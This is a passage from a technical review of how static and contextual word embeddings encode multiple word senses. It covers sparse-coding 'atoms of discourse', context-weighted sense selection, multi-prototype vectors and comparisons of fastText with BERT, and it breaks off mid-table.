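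An atom can stand in for a sense because, in Arora and colleagues' model of text, the vector for a clothing topic should point in roughly the same direction as the vector for the garment "tie". They therefore call the atoms *atoms of discourse*. Each atom represents a small region of topics rather than an exact point, since two topics tend to look alike to people when their inner product is above 0.85 and quite different when it is below 0.5. Most coefficients are positive, even though the method allows negative ones. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the topics under discussion explain a word's appearances better than absent topics do.

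### The atoms for "tie" and "spring"

The table shows some of the words nearest to each of the five atoms for "tie" and "spring". The procedure returns only the atoms, so the last column is a reader's interpretation.

| Word | Words near the atom | Closest meaning |
|---|---|---|
| tie | trousers, waistcoat, pants | garment |
| tie | season, league, championship | sports fixture |
| tie | goalless, equaliser, replay | drawn match |
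| tie | wires, cable, electrical | fastening, perhaps |
| tie | soprano, operatic, baritone | none |
| spring | months, beginning, year | season |
| spring | suspension, brakes, dampers | metal coil |
| spring | flowers, lilies, fragrant | season |
| spring | creek, river, brook | source of water |
| spring | winters, humid, temperatures | season |

Arora and colleagues say that the last atom or two are often mistakes, such as the opera atom for "tie". The other atoms do not match dictionary senses one to one. Three of the atoms for "spring" concern the season's dates, flowers and weather, while no atom covers the sense "to jump". Two of the atoms for "tie" concern sport.

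The atoms are closer to topics than to senses. One atom lies near "drowning", "overdose" and "gunshot", another near "mitochondria" and "membrane". A few are not quite topics, such as one near "slapping", "plucking" and "tossing", which are all things people do with their hands. Because many words share each atom, sparse coding connects senses across words, which is an advantage over clustering each word's occurrences separately. For example, the garment sense of "tie" and the clothing sense of "bow" should lie close to the same atom.

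Because words share atoms, the atoms represent senses only coarsely. WordNet has more than 100,000 groups of synonyms, and 2,000 atoms cannot give each of them its own direction. Adding atoms doesn't solve this. Khodak, Risteski and colleagues (2017) report in *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings* that the atoms become repetitive beyond a few thousand.

Khodak and colleagues describe senses more finely with a method they call *sense purification*. Given a word and one of its atoms, the method searches for a small group of words whose vectors are close to one another, to the word and to the atom. The group starts with the word alone and grows by adding whichever new member gives the best group. For "fox", the method can separate the television channel Fox News from the film company 20th Century Fox.

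Their French example "dalle" (a flagstone or slab) shows how coarse the atoms are without this step. The same atom best matched both the paving stone and a kind of flag, because English "flag" means both and translation had made both candidate meanings. The word groups separated the two, with "paving" and "tiling" in one and "pennant" in the other. However, the search for each group covered only words that WordNet relates to the candidate meaning, so much of the finer distinction came from WordNet rather than from the vector for "dalle".

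### How many atoms a word should have

The method gives "tie" five atoms because five is the limit, so the number doesn't show how many senses the word has. Arora and colleagues also tried letting the number vary, for example with a word's frequency, but the results were no better. They explain that a word's atoms tend to point in quite different directions, so the squares of its coefficients add up to at most about the squared length of its vector. As the number of atoms rises, some coefficients have to become small, and small coefficients are hard to tell from noise.

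The size of the dictionary makes this problem worse, because the more atoms there are, the more likely one is to resemble a given vector by chance. Among 2,000 random directions in 300 dimensions, the closest to a word's vector has a cosine of about 0.2 with it. So after the real senses are subtracted from a word's vector, the remainder will still slightly resemble some atom, which may be why "tie" was linked to opera. Learned atoms are not random directions, so 0.2 is only a rough guide.

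We can use the same figure to estimate which rare senses sparse coding will miss. If the noise in a word's vector is as long as the sum of its senses, a rare sense needs a cosine above about 0.2 with that sum to stand out from the best chance match. Based on the cosines in the previous section, a sense with 10% of the word's occurrences would fall below this threshold if weights followed shares, while one with 5% would exceed it if weights followed the logarithmic rule. A sense with 1% would be missed in both cases. Many senses are that rare, because a word's uses tend to be concentrated in a few of its senses. Khodak and colleagues give this as part of why small sense distinctions are hard to recover from text.

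Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, argue against using a fixed number of components because words differ in how many they need and how strong each one is. Their version of sparse coding lets the number vary and requires every coefficient to be zero or positive. Like k-SVD, it alternates between finding coefficients and updating the dictionary. It samples training words in proportion to their frequency, so common words influence the result more. They call the learned directions *word factors* and name each one after the words that use it most.

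The GloVe vector for "apple" has four major factors, labeled "technology", "fruit", "dessert" and "organism". The vector for "China" has factors for countries, Chinese place names and pottery, because the training text did not distinguish "China" from "china". The vector for "so" unexpectedly has a German factor, presumably because "so" is also a German word and the corpus contained some German text.

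Sparse coding separates homonyms well in these results, but the number of components is a poor estimate of the number of senses. "Fruit", "dessert" and "organism" all describe the same sense of "apple". "Won" has factors for matches, awards, sports and the past tense, although winning a match and winning an award are close to a single sense, and the past tense is not a sense. Sparse coding recovers properties that many words share, and a sense may correspond to one of these properties or to several together.

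Zhang and colleagues also tested the factors by changing word vectors and looking up the nearest word. Adding four times the "female" factor to "king" gave "queen", and adding four times the "vehicle" factor to "hospital" gave "ambulance". Each factor has length 1, while the average word vector has length 7.2. Subtracting the "book" factor from "kindle" gave "ipad". In these examples, the factors change vectors predictably, which is better evidence than a readable list of words. Subtracting the "technology" factor from "apple" and checking that only the fruit sense remains would test sense separation more directly.

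### Stability and leftover atoms

If the atoms reflect real structure in the vectors, different random starts should produce similar atoms. Arora and colleagues ran the algorithm several times and found that a large fraction of the atoms from one run had a very close match in another. When they combined two sets and merged the duplicates, the resulting set was about the same size, which is how they settled on roughly 2,000 atoms.

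The agreement is encouraging, but it may not carry over to other dictionaries. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to do a similar job on a language model's activations, can learn quite different features from different starting points when they strictly limit the number of active features. K-SVD also sets such a limit.

Some atoms have no clear meaning. In Arora and colleagues' dictionary, about 100 of the 2,000 atoms either occur in a very large number of words or have no words close to them. Arora and colleagues removed these atoms and suggested that such atoms absorb patterns the topic model cannot explain, such as grammar. Zhang and colleagues could not interpret just under 10% of their factors. Some of those were weakly active in more than a tenth of the vocabulary, and others grouped words by frequency. The grouping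 by frequency fits Wilson and Schakel's earlier finding that a word's frequency changes the direction of its vector.

### Picking true senses out of a lineup

Readable atoms for "tie" and "spring" could be lucky examples, so Arora and colleagues devised a test on 200 ambiguous words with 704 WordNet senses. College students described each sense with eight related words taken from dictionary definitions and example sentences. The test, which they call a *police lineup*, presents a word with its true senses and random senses of other words. For "bat", one true sense is described as "navigate nocturnal mouse wing cave sonic fly dark", and a distractor contains "court", "lawyer" and "judge".

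The program collects the atoms of the word and of its inflected forms, such as "bats". It then scores each candidate sense $L$ against each atom $a$. Let $v_L$ be an average of the vectors of the eight words, with less weight for frequent ones. The score is

$$\text{score}(a, L) = \left(a \cdot v_L - \overline{a' \cdot v_L}\right) + \left(v_w \cdot v_L - \overline{v_{w'} \cdot v_L}\right)$$

where the first bar is an average over all atoms $a'$ and the second an average over all words $w'$. Subtracting the averages keeps very general words from making a candidate look good for everything. Each atom nominates its two best candidates, and the program returns the nominees with the highest scores.

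When the program picked four of 20 candidates for each word, 65% of its picks were true senses (precision), and it found 75% of all true senses (recall). Choosing at random would give about 18% precision and 20% recall, because each word has 3.5 true senses on average. Human volunteers who had been told that average took the same test. The program did about as well as the non-native speakers, graduate students with seven to ten years of English. It still worked reasonably well with 50 candidates. Using GloVe vectors lowered precision by 2.3 points and recall by 5.8.

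This is good evidence that static vectors hold information about several senses of a word, but it does not show that the atoms alone hold it. Arora and colleagues added the second half of the score, which uses the whole word vector, because the atoms were too coarse. A candidate can score well on that half just by describing the word's main sense. The atoms also come from several word forms, so a sense missing from the vector for "tie" could enter through "tied". The distractors are random senses, mostly about unrelated subjects, so passing the lineup requires distinguishing subjects as different as bats and lawsuits, which is much easier than distinguishing two related senses of "paper".

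### What a classifier can read from a static vector

A classifier trained on labeled examples provides a different check that does not depend on finding the right atoms. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained such classifiers on 44,250 words and tested them on another 44,250. The classifiers often missed a word's rarer classes, as the previous section described.

The best F1 scores in the previous section came from a small neural network. A linear classifier scored 0.04 lower on ordinary 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors and 0.03 lower on the equal-weight sums. Since the gap is about the same size for vectors that are sums by construction, the gap on ordinary vectors is little evidence for or against their being weighted sums.

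The linear classifier's score rose from 0.72 with 100 dimensions to 0.75 with 400, while the score of a classifier that relied on a word's nearest neighbors fell slightly, from 0.74 to 0.73. The five nearest neighbors of a word covered 1.42 times as many different classes with 400 dimensions as with 200. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues suggest that the extra dimensions hold peculiarities of individual words, which affect overall similarity but leave the classes detectable. A linear classifier can therefore detect a sense in a word's vector even when none of the word's nearest neighbors has that sense.

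The classifiers did worse on words with many classes, finding only 60% to 70% of the classes when a word had more than three. Detection depended on a class's number of occurrences as well as its share. It was generally good for classes with about 20 or more occurrences and got worse below that.

These scores are an unreliable measure of how many senses a vector holds, for two reasons. The classes are broad, so two senses within one class count as one. The classifiers also did better on classes that often apply to the same words. If many words that name a person also name a place, a classifier can predict "location" from signs of "person" without detecting the location sense itself. Sparse coding can't exploit this correlation, but it has no labels to indicate which distinctions matter.

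### Input embeddings of language models

The evidence so far comes from word2vec, GloVe and similar vectors. A transformer also begins with one fixed vector per token, and several recent studies have looked for meaning in those vectors.

In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) divided the 50,265 input embeddings of RoBERTa-base, a model similar to BERT, into 200 clusters and read through each cluster. They set aside 74 clusters, which mostly contained symbols, word pieces or variants of a single word. Another 67 were clearly united by meaning, with themes such as clothing, body parts and military terms.

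Grindrod and Grindrod also compared the clusters with people's ratings of words, because reading clusters by eye leaves room for wishful interpretation. In a cluster around "horrible" and "disgusting", 95% of the rated words fell in the four least pleasant of eight categories, compared with 38% of all rated words. The distribution of pleasantness ratings was unusual in 27 clusters, and that of concreteness ratings in 60. They conclude that input embeddings already carry some meaning before attention acts on them.

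But their method places each token in exactly one cluster, which is sparse coding with one atom per token, so it cannot show whether the embedding of "bank" contains two senses. One cluster, labelled "colours and flavours", contains "orange", "chocolate", "purple" and "tomato". "Orange" and "chocolate" each name both a color and a food, so words with two meanings may have drawn two groups into one. A method that allowed several atoms per token could give such words a color atom and a food atom.

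At close range, input embeddings reflect meaning less clearly. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, examined six language models with between 135 million and 671 billion parameters and found that a token's nearest neighbors were mostly other spellings of the same word. In DeepSeek-V3-Base, the five nearest neighbors of "run" were all versions of "run" with different capitalization, spacing or punctuation, and did not include "running" or "ran". This is compatible with the RoBERTa clusters, which average about 250 tokens, enough to hold every spelling of "run" and many related words.

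Duplicate spellings could still interfere with sparse coding, which separates senses only because different words have to share atoms. If the vocabulary contains five versions of "run", they can share an atom that mixes all the senses of "run". Merging the versions before fitting the dictionary would reduce this risk. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), which includes experiments on a model's table of output vectors, gives an example of a feature that combines spelling and subject matter. One of the main features for "Twitter" is most active on "Twit", "Twe", "twe", "Hashtag" and "Twitter".

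Rare tokens pose a further problem for sparse coding. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, followed the input embeddings of Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B through training. The embeddings' agreement with human judgments of word similarity came close to its final level within about 10,000 steps, but the embeddings of less frequent words still had traces of their random starting values at the end of training. No shared atom can represent those traces, so a sparse dictionary must either leave them as error or fit them with meaningless atoms.

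A dictionary for input embeddings also has little training data. In the forum post *jake mendel's shortform*, Mendel notes that sparse autoencoders reconstruct an embedding table fairly well, but that this is easier than at later layers because the table has only one vector per token. Mendel proposes checking whether the reconstruction error shrinks as the model trains, and how much worse a model performs if its input embeddings are random and never change.

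Interpretable features are not enough to show that a model represents meanings. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) gave Pythia models random weights in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and sparse autoencoders found features in them that were about as easy to interpret as those from the trained models. An atom that seems to stand for a meaning in a transformer may therefore reflect little more than which tokens were in the dictionary's training data. This is less of a concern for word2vec, whose vectors are only meant to capture statistics of text.

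Sparse coding also assumes that each word has only a few components, and some of the meaning in input embeddings does not fit that assumption. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) built 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, each by averaging the difference between opposites across ten pairs. In Google's Gemma 3 models, the positions of 301 words on these scales had correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 with human ratings. Three dimensions accounted for 40% to 55% of the variation across the 28 scales. Almost every word has some position on a scale such as good–bad, so a sparse dictionary must either use one of the word's few atoms to represent that position or leave it out.

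Kozlowski and colleagues also showed that the models use this information. They shifted a word's input embedding along one scale, by about a third of the vector's length, and asked the model which of two opposites it associated with the word. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to associate it with "kind". In general, the side effect on another scale was proportional to the cosine between the two scales. Subtracting one sense of a word from its input embedding will therefore probably weaken related senses too.

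## Picking the right sense with static vectors and the surrounding words

Sparse coding gives "tie" the same five atoms in every sentence, so a program needs another way to choose between them when the word appears next to "silk shirt". In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora and colleagues use the surrounding words to choose. Their method uses only static vectors and unlabeled text, so it sets a baseline for transformers. A transformer does more than static vectors allow only if it does something that methods like this one cannot.

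### Weighing the atoms by context

Let $w$ be the word, $c$ the text around it and $a$ one of the word's atoms. The method assumes that, for a given atom, the word and the surrounding text are independent, so that $p(w, c \mid a) = p(w \mid a)\,p(c \mid a)$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(a \mid c, w) \propto \frac{p(a \mid w)\, p(a \mid c)}{p(a)}$$

Here $p(a \mid w)$ is the share of the word's uses that belong to the atom, and $p(a \mid c)$ measures how well the atom fits the surrounding text. Both reflect how common the atom is overall, so dividing by $p(a)$ avoids counting its overall frequency twice.

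Arora and colleagues estimate all three from the vectors. For $p(a \mid w)$ they use the word's sparse coding coefficients because, by Theorem 2, a sense's weight equals its share of the word's occurrences. For $p(a \mid c)$ they use $\exp(v_a \cdot v_c)$, where $v_c$ is an average of the surrounding words' vectors, with less weight on frequent words. They average $p(a \mid c)$ over random pieces of text to get $p(a)$.

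The estimate of $p(a \mid w)$ is the least reliable of the three. If real weights follow the logarithmic rule from the pseudoword experiments, a sense with 20% of a word's occurrences starts with a probability of about 0.41, and the context then has to correct this overestimate.

The table applies the rule to "tie" near "silk shirt", with made-up numbers and only three atoms.

| Atom | Share of the word's uses | Fit with the context, $p(a \mid c)/p(a)$ | Product | Final probability |
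|---|---|---|---|---|
| clothing | 0.3 | 8 | 2.40 | 0.93 |
| sport | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| wires | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Sport is the more common meaning, but the context outweighs it. The vector for this occurrence of "tie" is the average of the atoms, weighted by their final probabilities:

$$u_c = \sum_a p(a \mid c, w)\, v_a \approx 0.93\, v_{\text{clothing}} + 0.05\, v_{\text{sport}} + 0.02\, v_{\text{wires}}$$

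If "tie" instead appears near "goalless" and "replay", the context factors might be 0.2, 4 and 0.5, which gives weights of 0.02, 0.96 and 0.02. If the atoms are at right angles, the two vectors for "tie" have a cosine of about 0.08, while the vectors for two occurrences in clothing contexts have a cosine close to 1.

So these vectors group by sense too, even though the method only reweights components that the vector for "tie" already had. Clusters in a transformer's contextual vectors are therefore not evidence that the transformer constructs senses that were missing from the static vectors.

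The rule cannot return a meaning that the word's atoms lack. "Spring" had no atom for jumping, so the rule has to read "the cat was about to spring" as referring to a season, a metal coil or a stream. The rule also ignores word order, because $v_c$ is an average. In "after the cup final he loosened his tie", the football words are likely to pull the average towards sport, though a reader can tell from "loosened" that the tie is clothing.

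### Storing one vector per sense

Earlier methods learned several vectors for each word from its occurrences in text. In *Multi-Prototype Vector-Space Models of Word Meaning*, Reisinger and Mooney (2010) described each occurrence of a word by the other words in a 10-word window. They clustered the occurrences and kept the average of each cluster as a separate vector. They did not assume that the clusters were senses. One cluster for "position", for example, was close to "winds" and "gust", apparently because of reports on hurricanes.

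For "cell" in a sentence about a prisoner, a single vector gave "protein" as the most similar word, while the clustered version gave "incarcerated". Reisinger and Mooney asked people to choose between suggestions like these. People preferred the clustered version when the sentence used a word in a less common sense, but had no significant preference when it used the most common sense, as expected if a single vector mostly reflects the most common sense. Clustering also helped more with homonyms than with related senses.

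Huang and colleagues (2012) represented each context by an average of static vectors, clustered the contexts, relabeled the corpus with the cluster numbers and trained new vectors on it. This took a week for 6,000 words, according to Neelakantan, Shankar and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Non-parametric Estimation of Multiple Embeddings per Word in Vector Space*. Their own method clusters and trains at the same time, and took six hours:

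1. For each occurrence, average the vectors of up to five words on either side.
2. Find the closest of the word's cluster centers (three per word in most of their tests).
3. Adjust only the sense vector that belongs to that cluster, and move the center to include the new context.

A variant starts a new sense whenever no existing center is similar enough. For "fox", the three-sense version found the animal, the television network and what looks like a surname, whose neighbors include "Sawyer" and "Griffith".

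In *Geometry of Polysemy*, Mu, Bhat and Viswanath (2016) argue that averaging the vectors of the context words loses too much information. They instead represent the roughly 21 words around a target word by a *subspace*, the set of all weighted sums of three to five main directions. Four directions nearly always captured at least half of the variation among the context words' vectors, compared with an expected 20% for random words.

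They hypothesized that all the contexts of one sense share a direction, and tested this on "typhoon", which has a single sense. The word's vector had an average cosine of 0.69 with the subspaces of its own contexts and 0.31 with those of random contexts. For "crane", the subspaces of four contexts about machines intersected roughly along one direction, and those of four contexts about birds along another. The clustering algorithm alternates between assigning each context to the nearest shared direction and recomputing the directions. For "Columbia", it separated the Canadian province, the record label, the university, the District of Columbia and the river.

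Mu and colleagues remove the target word from each context before computing that context's subspace, so their clusters depend only on the surrounding words. Arora and colleagues also use the information about the word's senses contained in its own vector.

A third approach looks for the senses among a word's neighbors. *Word Sense Disambiguation for 158 Languages using Word Embeddings Only* (2020) starts from fastText, a static method that also gives vectors to parts of words. An algorithm links a word's nearest neighbors into a graph, splits the graph into dense clusters and averages the vectors in each cluster to get a sense vector. It then disambiguates an occurrence by comparing the sense vectors with the context. The method can only find senses that appear among the word's nearest neighbors, so it may miss rare ones.

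### How well these methods do

Arora and colleagues compared their method with three of the others on two tests. In the SemEval-2010 word sense induction task, a program gets about 40 short texts containing a word and must group them by sense. The task has two scores, the F-score, which tends to favor few clusters, and the V-measure, which tends to favor many. For the other test, people rated the similarity of about 2,000 pairs of words that they saw in sentences. A method's score is the rank correlation between its similarities and theirs.

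| Method | F-score | V-measure | Similarity in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, one vector per word | – | – | 0.573 |
| Skip-gram, one vector per word | – | – | 0.622 |
| Huang and colleagues | 38.1 | 10.6 | 0.657 |
| Neelakantan and colleagues | 47.3 | 9.0 | 0.567 |
| Mu and colleagues, 2 clusters | 57.1 | 7.3 | 0.637 |
| Mu and colleagues, 5 clusters | 44.1 | 14.5 | same method |
| Weighted atoms, 2 clusters | 58.6 | 6.1 | 0.652 |
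| Weighted atoms, 5 clusters | 46.4 | 11.5 | same method |

On sense induction, the atoms get a higher F-score and a lower V-measure than the method of Mu and colleagues, with either two or five clusters. The number of clusters affects the scores more than the choice between these two methods. With four clusters, the atoms score higher than the method of Neelakantan and colleagues on both measures. So the senses that sparse coding finds in ready-made vectors are about as useful for this task as senses learned from the text itself.

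The kind of ambiguity also affects how hard the task is. *Russian word sense induction by clustering averaged word embeddings* (2018) describes a contest with three sets of words. The task was much easier on the set made up mostly of homonyms, whose training words had exactly two senses each. The other two sets had many related senses, and their training words averaged 3.2 and 3.7 senses, respectively.

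The gain on similarity in context, from 0.622 for skip-gram to 0.652 for the atoms, is weaker evidence than it looks. Neelakantan and colleagues trained their own 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors, which also scored 0.652 with one vector per word and no use of context. Skip-gram scores can therefore differ between training runs by as much as the whole gain.

How a method compares words matters even more. In their own tests, Neelakantan and colleagues scored 0.693 when they weighted each sense by its fit with the context, but only 0.573 when they picked the single best sense. The 0.567 in the table is close to 0.573, so Arora and colleagues probably used the version that picks one sense. Reisinger and Mooney had also found that weighting the clusters worked better than choosing one. When a method misjudges the context, weighting still gives the right sense some influence instead of discarding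 it.

The test is also only partly about ambiguity. Of its 2,003 pairs, 241 compare a word with itself in two sentences. A single static vector always gives these pairs a similarity of 1, so any sensitivity to context should help. The other pairs compare different words, so much of the score depends on how well a method judges word similarity in general.

### Gains from random senses

In *Coming to Your Senses*, Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2018) tested whether using several vectors per word improves similarity scores because each vector captures a sense. To start from senses known to be correct, they used OntoNotes, a corpus of 1.5 million words with senses labeled by hand, and trained one skip-gram vector for each labeled sense. They then took the average similarity over all pairs of senses. Its correlation with human ratings in context was 0.626, compared with 0.640 for ordinary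 vectors trained on the same text.

The results were similar for pseudowords in Wikipedia, where there was far more text. Separating the two words that made up each pseudoword lowered the correlation from 0.643 to 0.552 when they were paired at random, but only from 0.659 to 0.657 when they were related in meaning.

Averaging may make correct senses score badly here. For "chair" and "table", the plain average includes the similarity between a table and the person who chairs a meeting, which should be low. The more cleanly a method separates the senses, the more these pairs lower the average.

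Dubossarsky and colleagues then assigned each occurrence of each word to a "sense" at random. The resulting vectors cannot represent real senses, but they did better than single vectors on the test of similarity in context. The table compares them with published methods, again using the plain average over pairs.

| Vectors | One vector per word | Average over "senses" |
|---|---|---|
| Neelakantan and colleagues, senses from context | 0.655 | 0.672 |
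| Ordinary skip-gram, random senses | 0.657 | 0.673 |
| Li and Jurafsky (2015), senses from context | 0.589 | 0.662 |
| Li and Jurafsky (2015), shuffled senses | 0.574 | 0.662 |

The random senses reproduced the published gains almost exactly, but they did not help in every case. On an older test of 353 word pairs without sentences, ordinary skip-gram scored 0.700 with one vector per word and 0.698 with random senses, although shuffled senses still raised scores for Li and Jurafsky's method.

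Dubossarsky and colleagues suggest a statistical reason. If $X_i$ and $X_j$ are the vectors that two words would get from a random batch of text, then

$$E[X_i \cdot X_j] = E[X_i] \cdot E[X_j] + \text{cov}(X_i, X_j)$$

A single vector per word estimates only the first term on the right. They argue that splitting the text into batches and averaging the similarities also recovers some of the covariance, but this only works if the batches for the two words are matched. Averaging over every pair of senses leaves the covariance out again, because for vectors of length 1 it gives the same number as the dot product of the two words' average vectors. The cause of the gain is therefore unclear, but the experiment doesn't depend on the explanation.

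The random-sense control addresses only part of the gain from multi-vector methods, because it uses the plain average over senses, which ignores the sentence. In tests by Neelakantan and colleagues, 300-dimensional vectors scored 0.653 with one general vector per word, 0.672 with the plain average over senses, and 0.693 when the context determined the weights. Random senses can account for the first gain of about 0.02, but nobody has shown that they account for the second, which comes from using the context.

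The control also doesn't apply directly to the atoms, because Arora and colleagues train only one vector per word. A suitable check would pair each word with the context of a different word. If the correlation stayed near 0.652, picking the right sense would explain little of the gain over skip-gram.

### What the surrounding words can do alone

Another possibility is that the surrounding words do nearly all of the work. Liu, McCarthy and Korhonen (2021), in *Measuring Context-Word Biases in Lexical Semantic Datasets*, measured this by hiding the target word from BERT. They trained one copy of the model on full sentences, another on sentences with the target word masked and a third with all of the text masked, which could learn only how common each answer was. They then computed

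$$\text{context share} = \frac{\text{score with the word hidden} - \text{score with no text}}{\text{score with full text} - \text{score with no text}}$$

A context share of 1 means that BERT does as well without the target word as with it. The word share is the corresponding measure when BERT sees only the target word.

| Task | Context share | Word share |
|---|---|---|
| Does a word have the same meaning in two sentences? (the WiC test) | 1.06 | 0.47 |
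| Choose a sense from the word's own list | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Find the sense among all of WordNet's senses | 0.24 | 0.65 |

On WiC, BERT did slightly better with the word hidden. When choosing from a list of the word's senses, it did nearly as well without the word, but the definitions in the list still gave it a good deal of information about what was hidden. The last task uses the same sentences without the list, and the context share drops to 0.24. Together, these two results suggest that the word supplies the candidate senses and the context determines which one applies. Arora and colleagues' rule has the same structure, with $p(a \mid w)$ for the candidates and $p(a \mid c)$ for the choice.

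People depend on the target word more than BERT does. One WiC item compares "a new breed of entrepreneurs" with "the breed of tulip", where the correct answer is "different". With "breed" hidden, a volunteer guessed "type", which means the same in both phrases, and so answered "same". After seeing "breed", the volunteer gave the correct answer. BERT answered "different" in every case, even when the researchers put "type" into both sentences. The researchers also tested 11 items where volunteers had guessed another plausible word that changed the answer. When they inserted that word, BERT kept its original answer in seven of the 11 items. High WiC scores are thus poor evidence that a model has identified the target word's meaning.

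This does not test static vectors, though. BERT processes the masked sentence through all of its layers, and it was trained largely to predict masked words. It may have recovered "breed", or at least a good deal about the missing word, from the rest of the sentence. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such models may be better than people at using partial text. Their control shows how much the context helps a transformer, but an average of the surrounding words' static vectors might help much less.

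### Static vectors and BERT on the same 20 nouns

Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues (2021) made a direct comparison in *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation*, using 20 ambiguous nouns, such as "bank", "crane" and "Java", each with two to five senses that people can easily tell apart. The sense labels came from Wikipedia links, and the nouns had on average 1,160 training sentences and 510 test sentences each.

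The static baseline averages the fastText vectors of all the words in a sentence and trains a linear classifier on these averages for each noun. The ambiguous noun appears in every sentence, so its own vector does almost nothing to distinguish the senses. The classifier has to rely on the other words, without regard to their order. The BERT method gives each test occurrence the sense with the nearest centroid, computed from the training sentences.

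| Method | Accuracy | Recall averaged over senses |
|---|---|---|
| fastText classifier | 93.8% | 84.9% |
| BERT-Base, nearest sense centroid | 94.0% | 94.5% |
| BERT-Large, nearest sense centroid | 95.8% | 96.4% |

Always choosing the most common sense gives an accuracy of 66.5%, and human annotators averaged about 98% on a sample. With static vectors, fastText reaches 93.8%, much closer to the human score than to the baseline and about the same as BERT-Base. The comparison favors fastText in one way, because its classifier learns which words matter, while the BERT method only computes averages. When Loureiro and colleagues trained BERT-Large itself on the task, its accuracy rose to 97.5%, with less than half fastText's error rate.

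The last column gives every sense equal weight, however rare, and fastText falls well behind on this score. Loureiro and colleagues call it macro-F1, but their figures for individual nouns match average recall, which is the share of each sense's occurrences that the method labels correctly, averaged over the senses. Unlike F1, recall does not penalize a method for assigning the rare sense too often.

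For the word "deck", the test set has 92 sentences about ships' decks and seven about decks on buildings. The published scores imply that fastText labeled every ship's deck correctly but only one of the seven building decks. BERT-Large labeled all seven building decks correctly but mislabeled eight ships' decks as parts of buildings. BERT-Large therefore has the higher recall averaged over the two senses, 95.7% against 57.1% for fastText, even though it made eight errors and fastText made six.

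FastText does poorly on rare senses partly because it has few training examples of them. "Pitcher" had 6,403 training sentences about baseball and 18 about containers, so a classifier loses little accuracy by ignoring the container sense. Loureiro and colleagues also trained on equal numbers of sentences per sense, which meant discarding most of the data for the common senses. Averaged over the 20 nouns, fastText's recall per sense rose by 4.6 points to 89.5%, while BERT-Large's fell by 0.5 to 95.9%. Balanced training closed a little under half of the gap between the two models, but it lowered fastText's accuracy by 5.8 points.

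The remaining gap of about six points is better evidence that BERT adds something, though it does not show what. BERT may use word order or give more weight to the words that matter for the target noun, and an average over the sentence does neither. Both could still be ways of selecting among stored senses. The task is also fairly easy for static vectors, because many of the nouns' senses belong to different subjects. On "Java", the island or the programming language, fastText reached 99.4%. On "club", which can be an association, a nightclub or a weapon, it reached 80.7%, compared with 85.1% for BERT-Large and 86% for people.

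## How well contextual vectors separate word senses

BERT's lead over static vectors on the 20 nouns came from a test with labeled examples. Researchers also judge separation by looking at maps of the vectors and by clustering them without labels. Senses look almost perfectly separate on the maps, but clustering on realistic text scores no better than treating every word as if it had one sense. Both results can be true of the same vectors because a map, a classifier and a clustering algorithm depend on different properties of them.

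### Maps of "die" and "bank"

*Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that maps the uses of a word. The tool finds 1,000 sentences containing the word in the introductions of Wikipedia articles and runs them through the 12-layer BERT-base. It then reduces the word's contextual vectors from 768 coordinates to two. On the map for "die", three meanings form widely separated clusters. Within one cluster, a sentence's position also reflects how many people died, a finer distinction than dictionaries usually make.

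The map shows fairly well which vectors are neighbors, but the width of the gaps between groups means little. UMAP, the method that draws the map, links each vector to its nearest neighbors and rescales the distances around each vector separately. It then places linked points close together and the others apart.

An invented example shows how misleading a UMAP map can be. Suppose a word has two senses with 500 occurrences each, and the two sense centroids are 10 units apart. Within each sense, each of the 768 coordinates varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. Two occurrences of the same sense are then typically 39.2 units apart, and two occurrences of different senses 40.4, a difference of only 3%. Yet nearly all of an occurrence's 15 nearest neighbors share its sense, so UMAP would draw two separate clusters. The separation is real, because the senses do not overlap along the line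 between their centroids. But the map does not show that sense accounts for only about 3% of the variation among the vectors.

Maps of this kind can also split a single random cloud of points into clumps if the method considers too few neighbors. Coenen and colleagues wrote the captions for the "die" clusters by hand, so the map does not show whether the clusters match senses that someone else labeled.

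*Does BERT Make Any Sense?* (Wiedemann et al., 2019) maps occurrences of "bank" with t-SNE, a method similar to UMAP, and marks each one with its existing label, one of six WordNet senses. It compares BERT with Flair and ELMo, two earlier models that process the text before a word and the text after it with separate networks. The senses are scattered across Flair's map and slightly separated on ELMo's, and some of them form clear clusters on BERT's. All three maps use t-SNE, so its tendency to widen gaps does not explain why only BERT's has clear clusters.

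### Classifying with labeled examples

Coenen and colleagues measured separation with the same nearest-centroid method as the test on the 20 nouns. They averaged the vectors of each sense's labeled occurrences in SemCor and tested on a standard collection of other texts. If a word did not appear in SemCor, they used its most common sense.

BERT's F1 score was 71.1, compared with 64.8 for always choosing the most frequent sense and 70.1 for the same method with ELMo. The gain is modest, partly because people also disagree about WordNet's senses. Loureiro and colleagues cite estimates of human performance of about 80% on WordNet's fine distinctions and 90% on coarser ones. If 80% is the realistic maximum, BERT closes about 40% of the gap between the most-frequent-sense baseline and that maximum.

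SemCor also has only about seven examples per sense on average, and none for many senses. Averaging helps even with a few examples, because the random differences between them partly cancel out. In the invented example above, comparing a new occurrence with one labeled example of each sense gives the right answer 84% of the time. With the average of three examples per sense, this rises to 97%. Loureiro and colleagues similarly found that, for their 20 nouns, centroids from three sentences per sense did almost as well as centroids from far more. But a sense with no examples has no centroid, so the method can never choose it.

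Coenen and colleagues then asked whether the information about senses takes up only some of BERT's 768 dimensions. They trained a matrix to project the vectors into fewer dimensions while bringing occurrences of the same sense together and moving different senses apart. As a control, they used random matrices of the same size.

| Dimensions kept | Learned projection | Random projection |
|---|---|---|
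| 768 | 71.3 | 70.7 |
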